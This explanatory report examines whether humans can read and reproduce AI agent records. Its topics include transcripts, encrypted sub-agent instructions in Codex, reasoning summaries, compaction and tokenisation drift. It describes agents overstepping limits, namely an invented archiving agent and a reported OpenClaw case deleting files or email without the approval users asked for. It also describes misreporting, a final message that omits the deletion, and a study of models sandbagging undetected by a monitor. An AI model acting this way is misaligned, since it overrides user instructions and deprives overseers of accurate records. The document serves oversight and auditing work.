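# Whether humans and auditors can read what an AI agent was asked and did

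## What is in an agent's record, and how does reading it differ from reproducing it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are ordinary software such as a command line, a web browser or a company's database. This lets it take many steps towards a task before it reports back. Because an agent acts as well as writes, the people responsible for it will want to know afterwards what it did and why. They turn to the transcript, the step-by-step record of one run, which holds the instructions, the text the model wrote, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned.

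Such a record can meet two standards. The first is that a person, an auditor or another AI system can understand it. The second is that someone can make the same behaviour happen again, on the same model or on another. A record can meet either standard without meeting the other.

### The loop and what it leaves behind

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The user types a request. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a few facts about the machine. From this input, the model outputs either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the call, appends the result to the input and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats. A reasoning model also writes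 a chain of thought, which is text for its own use, before it answers or acts.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that each have an ID number. A rule called the chat template turns the list of messages into one token sequence, which the model continues one token at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks one, usually with some randomness, in a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The context window is the set of tokens the model can draw on when it produces the next one, and every model has a maximum window size. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit, so harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary.

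An agent can also start other agents. According to OpenAI's documentation, each sub-agent in Codex does its own model and tool work, while the main agent waits for the results and combines them into one answer. A single request can therefore leave several records, and the user may only look at the main agent's.

The contents of an agent's log depend on who built the harness. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log can contain: model inputs, model outputs (including reasoning and tool calls), the environment's responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A conventional security log contains much less. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, it shows that a process started or a file changed, and the defender has to work out why. The extra detail also makes agent logs long. One transcript can run to hundreds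 of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research group that builds software for analysing transcripts.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that working out exactly what an agent saw can take considerable effort, because the test, the harness and the model provider each contribute part of the input. For example, according to Bolin, OpenAI's server writes the system message for Codex and decides the order of the opening items, so a developer who saves everything Codex sent still lacks part of what the model read.

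### One run in three forms

Here is an invented example. A user tells an agent to archive reports older than 90 days, and to ask before deleting anything. The agent deletes 14 files without asking. A log of messages and tool calls might look like this:

| Entry | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Archive the reports older than 90 days. Ask before deleting anything. |
| 2 | Tool call | List the files in /reports with their dates |
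| 3 | Tool result | 212 files, 14 of them older than 90 days |
| 4 | Tool call | Copy the 14 files to /archive |
| 5 | Tool result | 14 files copied |
| 6 | Reasoning | The old reports are in the archive now, so the originals are duplicates. Clearing them finishes the job. |
| 7 | Tool call | Delete the 14 files from /reports |
| 8 | Tool result | (no output) |
| 9 | Final message | Done. The 14 old reports are in the archive. |

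A reader of this table sees the rule in entry 1, the deletion in entry 7, and no question to the user between them. The reader also sees a possible reason for the deletion, since the agent seems to have treated the originals as leftovers from a move, which it thought the rule about deleting did not cover. This gives readers enough information to debate how bad the deletion was.

The one-line summary, "Cleared 14 reports older than 90 days," is accurate. A manager reading it would learn how many files the agent dealt with and how old they were, but not that "cleared" meant "deleted" or that the user had asked to be consulted first. Nothing in the summary would prompt anyone to open the full log.

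As token IDs, the same run is a list of several thousand numbers. The stretch around the deletion might be 200006, 5218, 200008, 48210, 771, 9035, 26, 14417, 200012. Most of these are made up, but three are real markers from harmony, the format OpenAI designed for its gpt-oss models: 200006 opens a message, 200008 opens its content, and 200012 marks a request to call a tool. (In the same scheme, "2 + 2 = 4." is encoded as 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13.) Someone who knows the markers can tell that a tool call happened here, but not what it did. Token IDs are the most exact of the three forms. Software with the right vocabulary can turn them back into text, and a rerun must give the model its input as token IDs. The summary is the quickest form to read, but it can't be used for a rerun.

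### Understanding it, trusting it, repeating it

The table above is legible, meaning that a given reader can understand its text, but a legible record can still be incomplete or false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. In its example, a booking agent's last message says that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. In the file example, entry 5 reports 14 copies, but only someone who opens the archive folder will know whether they are intact. Entry 6 also raises the problem of faithfulness, which is whether written reasoning reflects what determined the model's behaviour. The agent might have deleted the files for the reason it wrote down, or it might have been about to delete them anyway.

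Harnesses can also record incorrect information. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, studied 2,957 recorded runs of agents on made-up financial tasks and reports two problems with the logs. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed the temperature as zero, although the harness had never sent a temperature. When the harness could not find a decision in the model's answer, it recorded a default label, and nothing in the log distinguishes those labels from decisions the model made. Any reader would have found these entries clear. A draft internet standard by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, proposes a common format with a digital signature so that an auditor can detect later tampering, but the signature would not reveal an entry that was already wrong when the harness recorded it.

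Reproducing the behaviour can mean two things. Exact reproduction means running the same input and getting the same tokens. Behavioural reproduction means getting the same kind of action at a similar rate, though the words may differ. If 20 fresh runs of the archiving task ended in an unrequested deletion 13 times, an investigator would have good grounds to call the behaviour reproducible even if no two transcripts matched.

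*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how much a repeated run can differ from the recorded one. Six models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4 (none of them recent), each attempted 19 office-type tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request, so any variation came from the models. To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from one. The average over all pairs was 0.87. Yagubyan also measured the share of arguments, the details passed to each tool, that two runs had in common at the same step, which averaged 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. The models ran at temperature 1.0, a common default, so these figures describe agents as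 people usually deploy them, not the most consistent results that careful settings could achieve.

A high similarity score can hide the only difference the user cares about. Suppose that a second archiving run lists the files, copies them, and then calls a tool that asks the user a question instead of one that deletes files. One tool name out of three differs, so the similarity is 0.67. If only that name differed in a run of 30 calls, the similarity would be 0.97. Yagubyan also found that variation in the order of tools predicted failure but variation in arguments did not. The more consistent half of the model-task pairs got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the less consistent half. The finding about arguments seems plausible for search queries and date formats, but it would be a poor guide to a delete command, where the argument determines which files are deleted. *Recursive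 Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that an agent can fail the same way every time, so repetition does not imply success.

So a claim that a behaviour "reproduces" means little unless we know what was compared. Khatchadourian lists levels of comparison: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments, and the results they returned. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled faulty data records, all three runs reached the same decision in 84% of cases but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a human. Conversely, in three cases the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B used tools in the same order on every run but did not always reach the same decision.

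The rate of agreement also depends on the number of reruns. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, then *k* independent runs all agree with probability 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*. For the same agent, that is 73% with three runs and about 43% with eight. Khatchadourian ran the hosted models three times per case and the local ones eight, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

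### Four cases

An agent's record can be only legible, only exactly reproducible, both, or neither. All four cases occur or could easily occur, so the two properties are worth distinguishing.

The log of an ordinary script can be both readable and repeatable. A script that moves old reports every night writes one line per file, which anyone can follow, and given the same folder and date it will move the same files. Even so, repeating a run exactly can take extra work. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. After they restored the declared settings, 42 of the 71 matched the original on printed output, database changes and test verdicts. When they also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference was in printed output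 alone. They also found four cases in which the stored data differed although outputs and verdicts agreed, which a comparison of logs would have missed.

If the archiving agent uses a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, and its transcript is kept in plain text, a reader can follow every step but can't count on getting the same transcript again. Anthropic warns in its documentation that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero. Behavioural reproduction is still possible for anyone willing to pay for enough runs.

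An investigator may be able to reproduce an agent's reasoning exactly and still not understand it. Exact reproduction is most feasible with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. vLLM's *Batch invariance* describes a setting in vLLM, a program for running such models, that makes the output independent of how many other requests the machine is processing and in what order. If the sampling seed and the tool results are also fixed, the same input should give the same tokens. But the reasoning reproduced this way could be garbled. Transluce observed GPT-4o producing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeated failures at a task. GPT-4o is a hosted model, so that episode shows only that garbling happens. If it happened on a fixed open-weight setup, an investigator could reproduce the same gibberish as often as they liked without understanding it any better, although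 they could change the input and see what the agent did differently.

**Some records can be neither read nor reproduced.** In early June 2026, Codex began to encrypt the instructions that a main agent passes to its sub-agents, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported. The session history then held an unreadable string instead of a description of the task. The model is hosted, so a run can't be repeated exactly either. If the archiving job had gone through a sub-agent under this arrangement, the developer could not have checked whether the words "ask before deleting anything" ever reached the agent that deleted the files. Running the whole job again would produce a new instruction, also unreadable.

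## What is hidden, encrypted or summarised before the reader sees it?

Codex now encrypts its instructions to sub-agents, so the session log shows ciphertext that only someone with the right key can read. The same field used to contain ordinary sentences. The blog post *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives the example "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."

### What the main agent told the sub-agent

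OpenAI made the change in pull request #26210 (a pull request is a proposed edit to a program's code). According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Encrypted Delegation Problem*, a post on a blog about Codex, OpenAI merged it on 5 June 2026 and released it in version 0.138.0 three days later. It affects the three tools that a main agent uses to start a sub-agent, send it a message or give it more work. An instruction now travels like this:

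1. The main agent's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes a call to one of the three tools, with the task in plain words.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the task and sends the call to the developer's machine.
3. Codex, running on that machine, saves the encrypted string. The field that used to hold the readable task stays empty.
4. To deliver the task, Codex sends the string back to OpenAI.
5. The server decrypts it and gives the sub-agent's model the plain text.

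OpenAI and both models can therefore read the instruction, but the developer can't. Nor can any monitoring software on the developer's machine that might have checked the task before the sub-agent started work. The Codex program is open source, but its code can't recover the text.

Whether tasks are encrypted depends on the model, because the encryption is part of MultiAgentV2, a newer protocol for running several agents. Sol and Terra, the two larger versions of GPT-5.6, use that protocol even if the developer switches it off in the settings. Luna, the smallest version, still uses the older protocol, which leaves tasks readable. Accounts of GPT-5.5 differ. The Decoder reported in mid-July that OpenAI had apparently moved it back to readable tasks, after a period in which developers could not turn the encryption off. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed GPT-5.5 as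 encrypted two days later, but based this on a bug report from 4 July, so The Decoder's account is probably more current. Vaughan also notes a second edit, merged on 14 July, which removed the task text from the command that lists running agents.

Most of the sub-agent's record is still readable, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the result it returned. If a sub-agent had done the archiving job, the developer would see it delete the files. But because the instructions it was given are encrypted, the developer couldn't tell whether it ignored the user's rule or never received it, and those two problems would need different fixes.

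The readable parts of a call may offer clues to what the sub-agent was asked. OpenAI's guide to the multi-agent feature of its API, which lets developers build a similar system into their own software, includes a sample call that starts a sub-agent. The message is encrypted, but the task's name and a setting called `fork_turns` are readable. The setting controls how much of the main agent's context the sub-agent receives, and in the sample it is "all". With that value, the archiving sub-agent would presumably have had the user's own words in its context window, whatever the hidden message contained. A task name like "delete_old_reports" would also be informative. The guide covers the API and not Codex, so a Codex log might not offer the same clues.

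In principle, a developer could still rerun an encrypted instruction they can't read. Codex already sends the encrypted string back to OpenAI without decrypting it. If the server still accepted an old string, the developer could send it 20 more times and count how many new sub-agents deleted the files. This would measure how often that exact instruction leads to a deletion, but it wouldn't reveal whether the instruction mentioned asking first. I wouldn't count on this working in practice, because The Decoder reports that the server sometimes fails to decrypt a task even in ordinary use.

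### Why OpenAI did it, and whether it could undo it

OpenAI has given no reason for the change, but The Decoder discusses two guesses. One is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Instructions from one agent to another would be good training data. The other is that it wants to protect privacy, since its API already encrypts intermediate data so that customers can send it back later without OpenAI having to store it as plain text.

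The privacy explanation accounts for encrypted strings passing through the developer's machine, but not for why the developer can't also keep a readable copy, as Codex allowed before June. Preventing distillation would explain that, and also why OpenAI exempted Luna, since the smallest model is the least worth copying. But OpenAI's API guide now lists all the GPT-5.6 models as supporting its multi-agent feature, with encrypted messages, so Luna's exemption in Codex may just have been due to timing.

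Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment company Zolvat, has proposed a way to keep the encryption and restore a readable record. In issue #28058, which he filed on 13 June, he suggested that the main agent supply the task twice, once in the encrypted field for the sub-agent and once in a readable field that Codex saves locally. Codex would reject a call if the readable field were empty. Remizov also wrote a working version that lets the developer choose encrypted messages, encrypted messages with a readable copy, or plain text.

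As Vaughan describes the proposal, Codex would check that the readable copy exists but could not check that it matches the encrypted message. The model could write "archive the old reports and ask before deleting anything" in the copy and only "archive the old reports" in the real instruction, even without intending to deceive, because models often paraphrase. The developer would then have a reassuring record of an instruction that the sub-agent never received. It would be safer for OpenAI's server to make the copy, since it handles the plain text before encrypting it, although developers would then have to trust OpenAI to copy it correctly.

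Vaughan's workarounds vary in how much they recover. One is to tell the main agent to write a note in a file before it delegates anything. This has the same weakness as Remizov's copy, and the agent might also fail to write the note. Using Luna gives a true record, but Luna is a weaker model. A developer can also avoid the built-in sub-agents by having one Codex session write its recommendation to a file and an ordinary script pass the contents to a second session as its instructions. The file then contains the actual instructions rather than a description of them. Citing a third-party guide, Vaughan adds that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps delegated tasks readable in its local history.

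OpenAI's only reported comment, made to the magazine InfoWorld, is that the protocol "remains under development". According to Vaughan (2026), the issue was still open on 27 July with no official reply. Enterprise and Edu customers may have another source in the Codex activity logs that OpenAI provides through its Compliance Platform. As of July, OpenAI had not disclosed whether those logs include readable instructions, which is a problem for any firm whose regulator expects a record of the instructions.

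By November 2026 OpenAI was treating encrypted messages as a normal part of its multi-agent API. The guide also lists the feature as a beta for several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Messages from sub-agents back to the main agent are also encrypted, but the guide's sample code prints the text that sub-agents write as they work, so an application can still collect that text. Each encrypted message has a readable sender and recipient, so an auditor could accurately map who wrote to whom, and when, without knowing the messages' contents.

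### What providers show of the model's reasoning

Codex users couldn't read the model's reasoning even before June. It reaches their machines encrypted, and Codex sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from it. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that hiding instructions is a bigger step than hiding reasoning, since reasoning stays within one model while an instruction tells another agent what to do. That seems right for assigning blame. But in the archiving log, the only sign of why the agent deleted the files was a line of reasoning in which it decided that the originals were now duplicates. Without that line, a reader would know that the agent broke a rule but could only guess why.

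Companies have withheld raw reasoning for about as long as they have sold reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said users would see a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, for reasons that included user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. The monitoring argument is that a chain of thought is useful for catching bad intentions only if the company doesn't train it to look presentable, and without that training, it may contain things the company doesn't want customers to see.

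Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed its reasoning in full. With the Claude 4 models three months later, Anthropic switched to summaries written by a separate model, which it said would help to prevent misuse. It told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. Google also moved to summaries in May 2025, saying that their more structured format would make its Gemini models easier to understand and debug. All three companies' APIs can also return encrypted data that the customer can't read but can send back to give the model access to its earlier reasoning. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning in full, and providers sometimes give the full text to outside evaluators with whom they have an agreement.

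A customer may not even get a summary. OpenAI's guide states that reasoning summaries are unavailable when the multi-agent feature is on, so the most complicated runs come without them. Hyrax's *Codex Encrypted Sub-Agent Prompts* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, also claims that summaries for GPT-5.6 began coming back as empty placeholders in July. This is weak evidence, and the cause could have been a bug.

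### Can visible reasoning stand in for hidden reasoning?

A developer who can't see a model's hidden reasoning might ask the model to reason in its visible answer instead. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tests how good a substitute this is. It compares six models' internal reasoning, written in the thinking phase, with external reasoning that the researchers elicited in the visible answer. Some of the models are open-source and others are proprietary.

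Internal and external reasoning differed in several recurring ways, including how much the model talked to itself, checked its work, backtracked from an idea, planned the wording of its reply, and organised the text with signposts. For some models, one or two of these features were enough to tell the two apart with more than 90% accuracy. The differences varied by model family, and classifiers trained on the other models did poorly on Claude models. Internal and external reasoning differed more on harder problems and when the reasoning changed the final answer, which are the cases where a reader would most want to see the internal reasoning.

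A difference in style may not affect whether misconduct can be detected, so the researchers also tested monitoring directly. In one experiment, models had to sandbag, or deliberately perform worse than they could, while knowing that a monitor would read their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded without being detected 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output, compared with 8% when it reasoned in its thinking phase. This was because models tended not to state their intentions explicitly in visible output. In a second experiment, models followed hints to an answer, and a monitor again found this much harder to detect when the reasoning was in the visible output.

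I would take the direction of this result more seriously than the exact numbers, because Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model and its figures come from a task in which the researchers had set up the covert behaviour. Still, the study undermines the obvious workaround of telling an agent to explain its reasoning before each step. If the archiving agent had that instruction, its explanations might be accurate for the first 200 harmless steps and then omit the reasoning that mattered.

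The study doesn't measure what a provider's summary leaves out. In its experiments, the model under test wrote the external reasoning itself, whereas a summary is normally a second model's description of reasoning the first has already written. The summariser might drop an incriminating line because it is short, or keep it because it is striking. One could test this by running raw reasoning that contains a known statement, such as "the user wanted to be asked, but I'll skip that", through the summariser many times and counting how often the statement appears in the summary. Anyone could do this with an open-weight model and their own summariser, but for a closed model it would require access to the raw reasoning. Without such a test of the particular summariser, the absence of incriminating statements from a summary is weak evidence that the reasoning contained none.

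### Summaries that replace the agent's memory

If a reasoning summary omits something, the reader misses it but the agent is unaffected. Compaction affects the agent too, because it replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary that the agent then has to work from.

When Codex compacts a conversation, OpenAI's servers produce the shorter version and return it as an encrypted block, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source*. A developer with a complete log of the commands up to that point may still not know which parts of the conversation the agent can use afterwards. In OpenAI's multi-agent API, compaction is on by default and runs separately for the main agent and each sub-agent, so two agents on the same job can end up with different versions of what happened.

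To see how this can go wrong, imagine that the archiving agent has 40 folders to work through instead of one. After 22 folders and several hundred tool calls, the harness compacts the conversation to something like this:

> The user wants reports older than 90 days moved to the archive. Folders 1 to 22 are finished, and folder 23 is next. The copy command needs the full path.

The summary is accurate and describes the work sensibly. The summariser kept the point about file paths because it had come up constantly, but left out the rule about asking before deleting because the agent had never tried to delete anything in those 22 folders. In folder 23, the agent copies the old reports, notices that the originals are still there and deletes them without asking.

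When the agent deleted the files, the rule was no longer in its context window, so its mistake was arguably no worse than that of an employee who was never told the rule. Someone reading the full log would find the rule at the top and the deletion several hundred entries later, and would naturally conclude that the agent disobeyed. A harness can reduce this danger by keeping the user's messages word for word and compacting only the rest.

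The same words can go missing at several points in a run, with different results:

| Text that omits "ask before deleting anything" | Who relies on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's reasoning | The person reading the log | The agent acts as it would have anyway, but the reader can't tell whether it considered the rule |
| Compaction summary | The agent | The agent continues without the rule, even though the full log may still contain it |
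| Instruction to a sub-agent | The sub-agent | The sub-agent may never have had the rule |
| Sub-agent's report of its work | The main agent | The main agent may not find out about the deletion, and tells the user that all is well |

Compaction also makes the deletion harder to reproduce. If an investigator restarts the agent from the full log, the agent gets the rule again and may stop and ask on every attempt. The investigator may then wrongly conclude that the deletion was a fluke. The rerun has to start from the compacted input that the agent actually had. Rerunning the whole job may not reproduce the deletion either, because a model writes the summary and might include the line that was dropped the first time. If the summary is encrypted, the investigator could perhaps resend the block and see the deletion happen again, but still wouldn't know that a missing rule caused it.

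A real case from February 2026 closely resembles this example. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on social media how OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, had started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she concluded that the agent had lost her instruction in the process. Confirming her diagnosis would require the text of the summary the agent was working from.

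A milder failure is better documented. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had a Codex agent running GPT-6.1 Sol choose a research question, carry out the study and draft a paper within 12 hours. Pauses caused by usage limits didn't count towards the 12 hours, so the agent had reason to extend its deadline when a message told it to resume. In three of the five reported runs, after an automatic compaction, the agent mistook a resumption message it had already answered for a new one and extended its deadline again. In one run it noticed the mistake and withdrew the extra entry.

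The extensions were no longer than 260 seconds, about 0.6% of the time allowed, and did no harm. The type of error is more worrying, because if the old message had been "yes, go ahead and delete those", an agent that took it for a new one might have deleted a second batch of files that nobody had approved. The error also made the research agent's own timeline wrong, and a reader with no other record would have had no reason to doubt it. Fujimura could correct the times because a separate agent, which managed the sessions, kept its own records.

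### Finding the cuts in a long run

An auditor who wants to know whether a rule survived compaction first has to find out when the compaction happened. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for this and related purposes, developed at the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. The program, also called Transect, places the events of a run on a timeline, numbered by the model's outputs, with links back to the transcript. One component extracts each compaction recorded in the log, along with the number of tokens in the context before and after it, where available. For logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, it also saves the prompt used to request the summary, if recoverable. A reader can then check whether anyone told the summariser to preserve the user's instructions.

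Some logs don't record compactions. For these, Transect can look for sudden drops in context size, since a conversation that shrinks from one request to the next has probably lost something. It labels compactions found this way as inferred so that readers don't confuse them with recorded ones. If the log included token counts, this method would show that a compaction probably took place even where the summary was encrypted.

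Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a single long run, in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run included 554 tool calls by the main agent, 57 messages from a human operator and 8 compactions. The researchers checked whether the agent tended to change what it was doing after a compaction. A new phase of work began within three tool calls in three of the eight cases, and within ten in one more. They describe this as co-occurrence, not an effect. There is little reason to suspect an effect, because the run had 129 phases across 580 outputs by the main agent, so a new phase would be unremarkable within ten steps of almost any point.

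A timeline narrows the search, but to find out whether an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" survived a particular compaction, someone still has to read the text from before and after it, if both are readable.

### What comes back from a sub-agent

Sub-agents shorten the record by design. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a documentation page from before the encryption, recommends that sub-agents return summaries instead of raw intermediate output. Test logs, error messages and exploratory notes can otherwise bury the user's requirements in the main agent's context, and models become less reliable as that context fills up. A developer could still switch to a sub-agent's own thread to see its work.

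The main agent knows only what the sub-agent reports. If the archiving sub-agent returned "14 reports archived, folder tidied", the main agent would have little reason to ask what "tidied" meant, and would probably tell the user that the job was done. The user would then be reading a summary of a summary, which could leave out what the tidying involved without either agent having written anything false.

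In the run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, the main agent started 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the 13 million tokens. Someone who read the main agent's whole transcript would have seen about a ninth of what the models wrote, plus whatever the sub-agents reported back. The researchers say that better records of those reports would have helped them trace who contributed what.

Agents on the same job often share files, which gives readers a way to follow the work without depending on the agents' messages or their descriptions of what they did. The log recorded many of the occasions when one agent opened a file that another had written. It contains 922 such records, 346 of which connect one sub-agent to another. In one case, a sub-agent was told to address five major and four minor criticisms in a review of the draft paper, and the log shows it opening that review. A reader could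 check its next edits to see which criticisms it addressed. However, opening a file doesn't prove that the agent used its contents, and Transect could not establish the purpose for 558 of the 922 records.

The review example also depended on a readable instruction, as does the part of Transect that sorts sub-agents into categories such as citation checkers and reviewers. By default, it sorts them by what the main agent asked each one to do. An experimental setting adds a sample of what the sub-agent did, but it still requires the text of the task. If the same 79 sub-agents had been given their tasks through Codex's encrypted messages, the classifier would have received only ciphertext.

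## Does the text in the log match what the model read and wrote?

A plain-text log can differ from what the model read and wrote, even if nothing in it is encrypted or summarised. Software turns the model's token IDs into the messages that the log stores, and turns them back into IDs for the model's next step. Some of the differences this introduces are invisible to a reader and matter only to someone who wants to rerun the model, but others would change what the reader concludes about the agent.

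### Splitting text and joining it again

A tokeniser is a program that converts text to token IDs and back. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines formally. Encoding starts with one token per character, then joins neighbouring tokens into longer ones by following a fixed list of merge rules. The same text always gives the same tokens, which are called its canonical encoding. Decoding looks up the text of each token and joins the pieces.

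Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, [a], [b] and [ab], and one merge rule, which joins [a] to a [b] that follows it.

1. The model writes [a] and then [b]. It can do this because it picks each token from the whole vocabulary, and the merge rule plays no part in the choice.
2. The harness decodes the two tokens, and the log stores "ab".
3. An investigator who wants to rerun the model encodes "ab". The tokeniser starts with [a][b], applies the merge rule and returns [ab].

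The text in the log is correct, but the investigator now has a token sequence that the model didn't write, and can't tell this from the text. The number of possible original sequences grows quickly with the length of the text. Text made of *n* copies of "ab" has 2^*n* encodings, so ten copies could have come from any of 1,024 sequences.

Vieira and colleagues give real examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

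| Tokens written | IDs | Tokens after decoding and encoding again | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| t, he | 83, 258 | the | 1169 |
| Th, ing | 817, 278 | T, hing | 51, 722 |
| Th, inging | 817, 14146 | T, hing, ing | 51, 722, 278 |

The result can be shorter than the original, the same length or longer. *No Token Left Behind*, a post by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running and training models, describes tokenisers as typically choosing the longest match. The second row is a counterexample, since "Th" is in the vocabulary and longer than "T". Guessing the canonical split by eye is therefore unreliable.

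vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* reports a case from practice. A model may write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokeniser may later split the same word into "HAV" and "ING". vLLM's name for this kind of mismatch is retokenisation drift.

vLLM's account, like most accounts of the problem, concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program raises the probability of the token choices that led to good scores. If the training program re-encodes stored text, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose, which can make training unstable. The blogger dangkai4u argues that the mismatch also matters outside training, wherever software saves computation by reusing results from an earlier prompt that starts the same way. None of these accounts deals with auditing, so their relevance to auditors is an inference. It is a fairly safe one when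 an auditor feeds stored text back into a model, because the same operation causes the trouble in training.

### How often the split changes

*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models mostly write canonical sequences. Dong and Qin (2026) measured the exceptions in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*. They had four open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each write 2,048 completions in each of three settings. They then decoded and re-encoded the completions and compared the resulting token IDs with the originals. Up to 5.2% of completions changed for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, and at most 0.39% changed for the other three. At most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. In most cases, the tokeniser had merged tokens that the model wrote separately.

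These completions were at most 200 tokens long, and an agent writes far more. If the chance of a change in one completion is *p*, a run of 30,000 tokens, or 150 such lengths, contains at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^150. A change is almost certain when *p* is 5.2%, but the probability falls to 44% at 0.39% and to 7% at 0.05%, the lowest nonzero rate Dong and Qin found. These estimates are rough because they treat the 200-token stretches as independent and assume that tool calls behave like the arithmetic answers in the study. Still, they suggest that an auditor can't assume a long text log will re-encode to the original tokens, even for a model that rarely departs from the canonical split.

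The evidence on how much this harms training is mixed. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on the same stored answers. One model in each pair got the original tokens, and the other got a version with a tenth of the tokens split in two. The model with the original tokens finished with higher accuracy in 14 pairs. Its average advantage across all pairs was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average effect could be zero. A tenth is also over a hundred times the highest rate of change they found when they only re-encoded text.

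### What the chat template adds

The chat template makes larger changes. *Agentic RL* (2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, prints the token IDs for a short conversation with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The user asks "What's 2+2?" and the assistant answers "4." The template turns this into 40 tokens. Nine encode the two messages, and ten are markers, role names and line breaks that separate the speakers. The other 21 make up a system message that neither speaker wrote, which says that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and is a helpful assistant.

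A log of the two messages would omit 31 of the 40 tokens. Most readers wouldn't need the missing tokens, but anyone rerunning the model would need all of them. Using the same model in another program may not restore them because, according to vLLM, a single Llama model can have several templates in its own software and another in Hugging Face's.

The markers are special tokens, so each has its own ID and the tokeniser doesn't build it from smaller pieces. In a log that stores only text, a real marker can be hard to tell from ordinary text that spells out its name. Dong and Qin found three completions in which a Llama model had spelled out a marker in ordinary tokens. When they encoded the text again, the tokeniser produced the real marker. This could happen more often with an agent that reads web pages. If a page included the text of the marker that opens a user's message, a rerun from the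 text log might present the rest of the page to the model as an instruction from the user.

A template can avoid this by never producing one continuous block of text. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the template for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a program that builds the token sequence directly.

### What the template and the parser change

When an agent calls a tool, the model writes the call as text, and a parser turns that text into a structured object so that the harness can run the right tool. At the next step, the template writes the object out as text again, which may differ from the original. In an example from LMSYS, the model wrote `{"cmd":"ls"}` and the template rewrote it as `{"cmd": "ls"}`, with an extra space. In an example from NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections*, a one-line request for the weather in San Francisco becomes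 eight lines. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases in which software stored a tool call and wrote it out again with different spacing or field order, and the text changed in all nine.

Some parsers make changes that, unlike differences in spacing, could mislead a reader. According to vLLM, some silently correct errors in the model's JSON, the format in which models usually write tool calls. If the archiving agent started to write a command to delete `/reports/2024-03.pdf` but hit its output limit after `/reports`, a parser that added the missing quotation mark and bracket would turn the fragment into a valid command to delete the whole folder. The log would show only the completed command, and its reader would blame the model for choosing to delete the folder.

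Small errors also occur where one message ends and the next begins. Qwen3 stops writing at the marker that ends its turn, but its template puts a line break after that marker, so the model's output is one token shorter than the template's version. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by writing the marker that opens the next message, so it has to predict whether that message will come from the user or from a tool. If the prediction is wrong, the harness has to replace the marker. LMSYS's training software corrects both errors. A message log would normally show neither the model's marker nor the replacement.

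Templates sometimes add words to the prompt. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for customers, gives an example in *The Benchmark Gap*. When customers' software sent earlier messages to Kimi K2.5 with the reasoning field explicitly empty, the template inserted the word "none" into the prompt, although the field would have been blank in the log.
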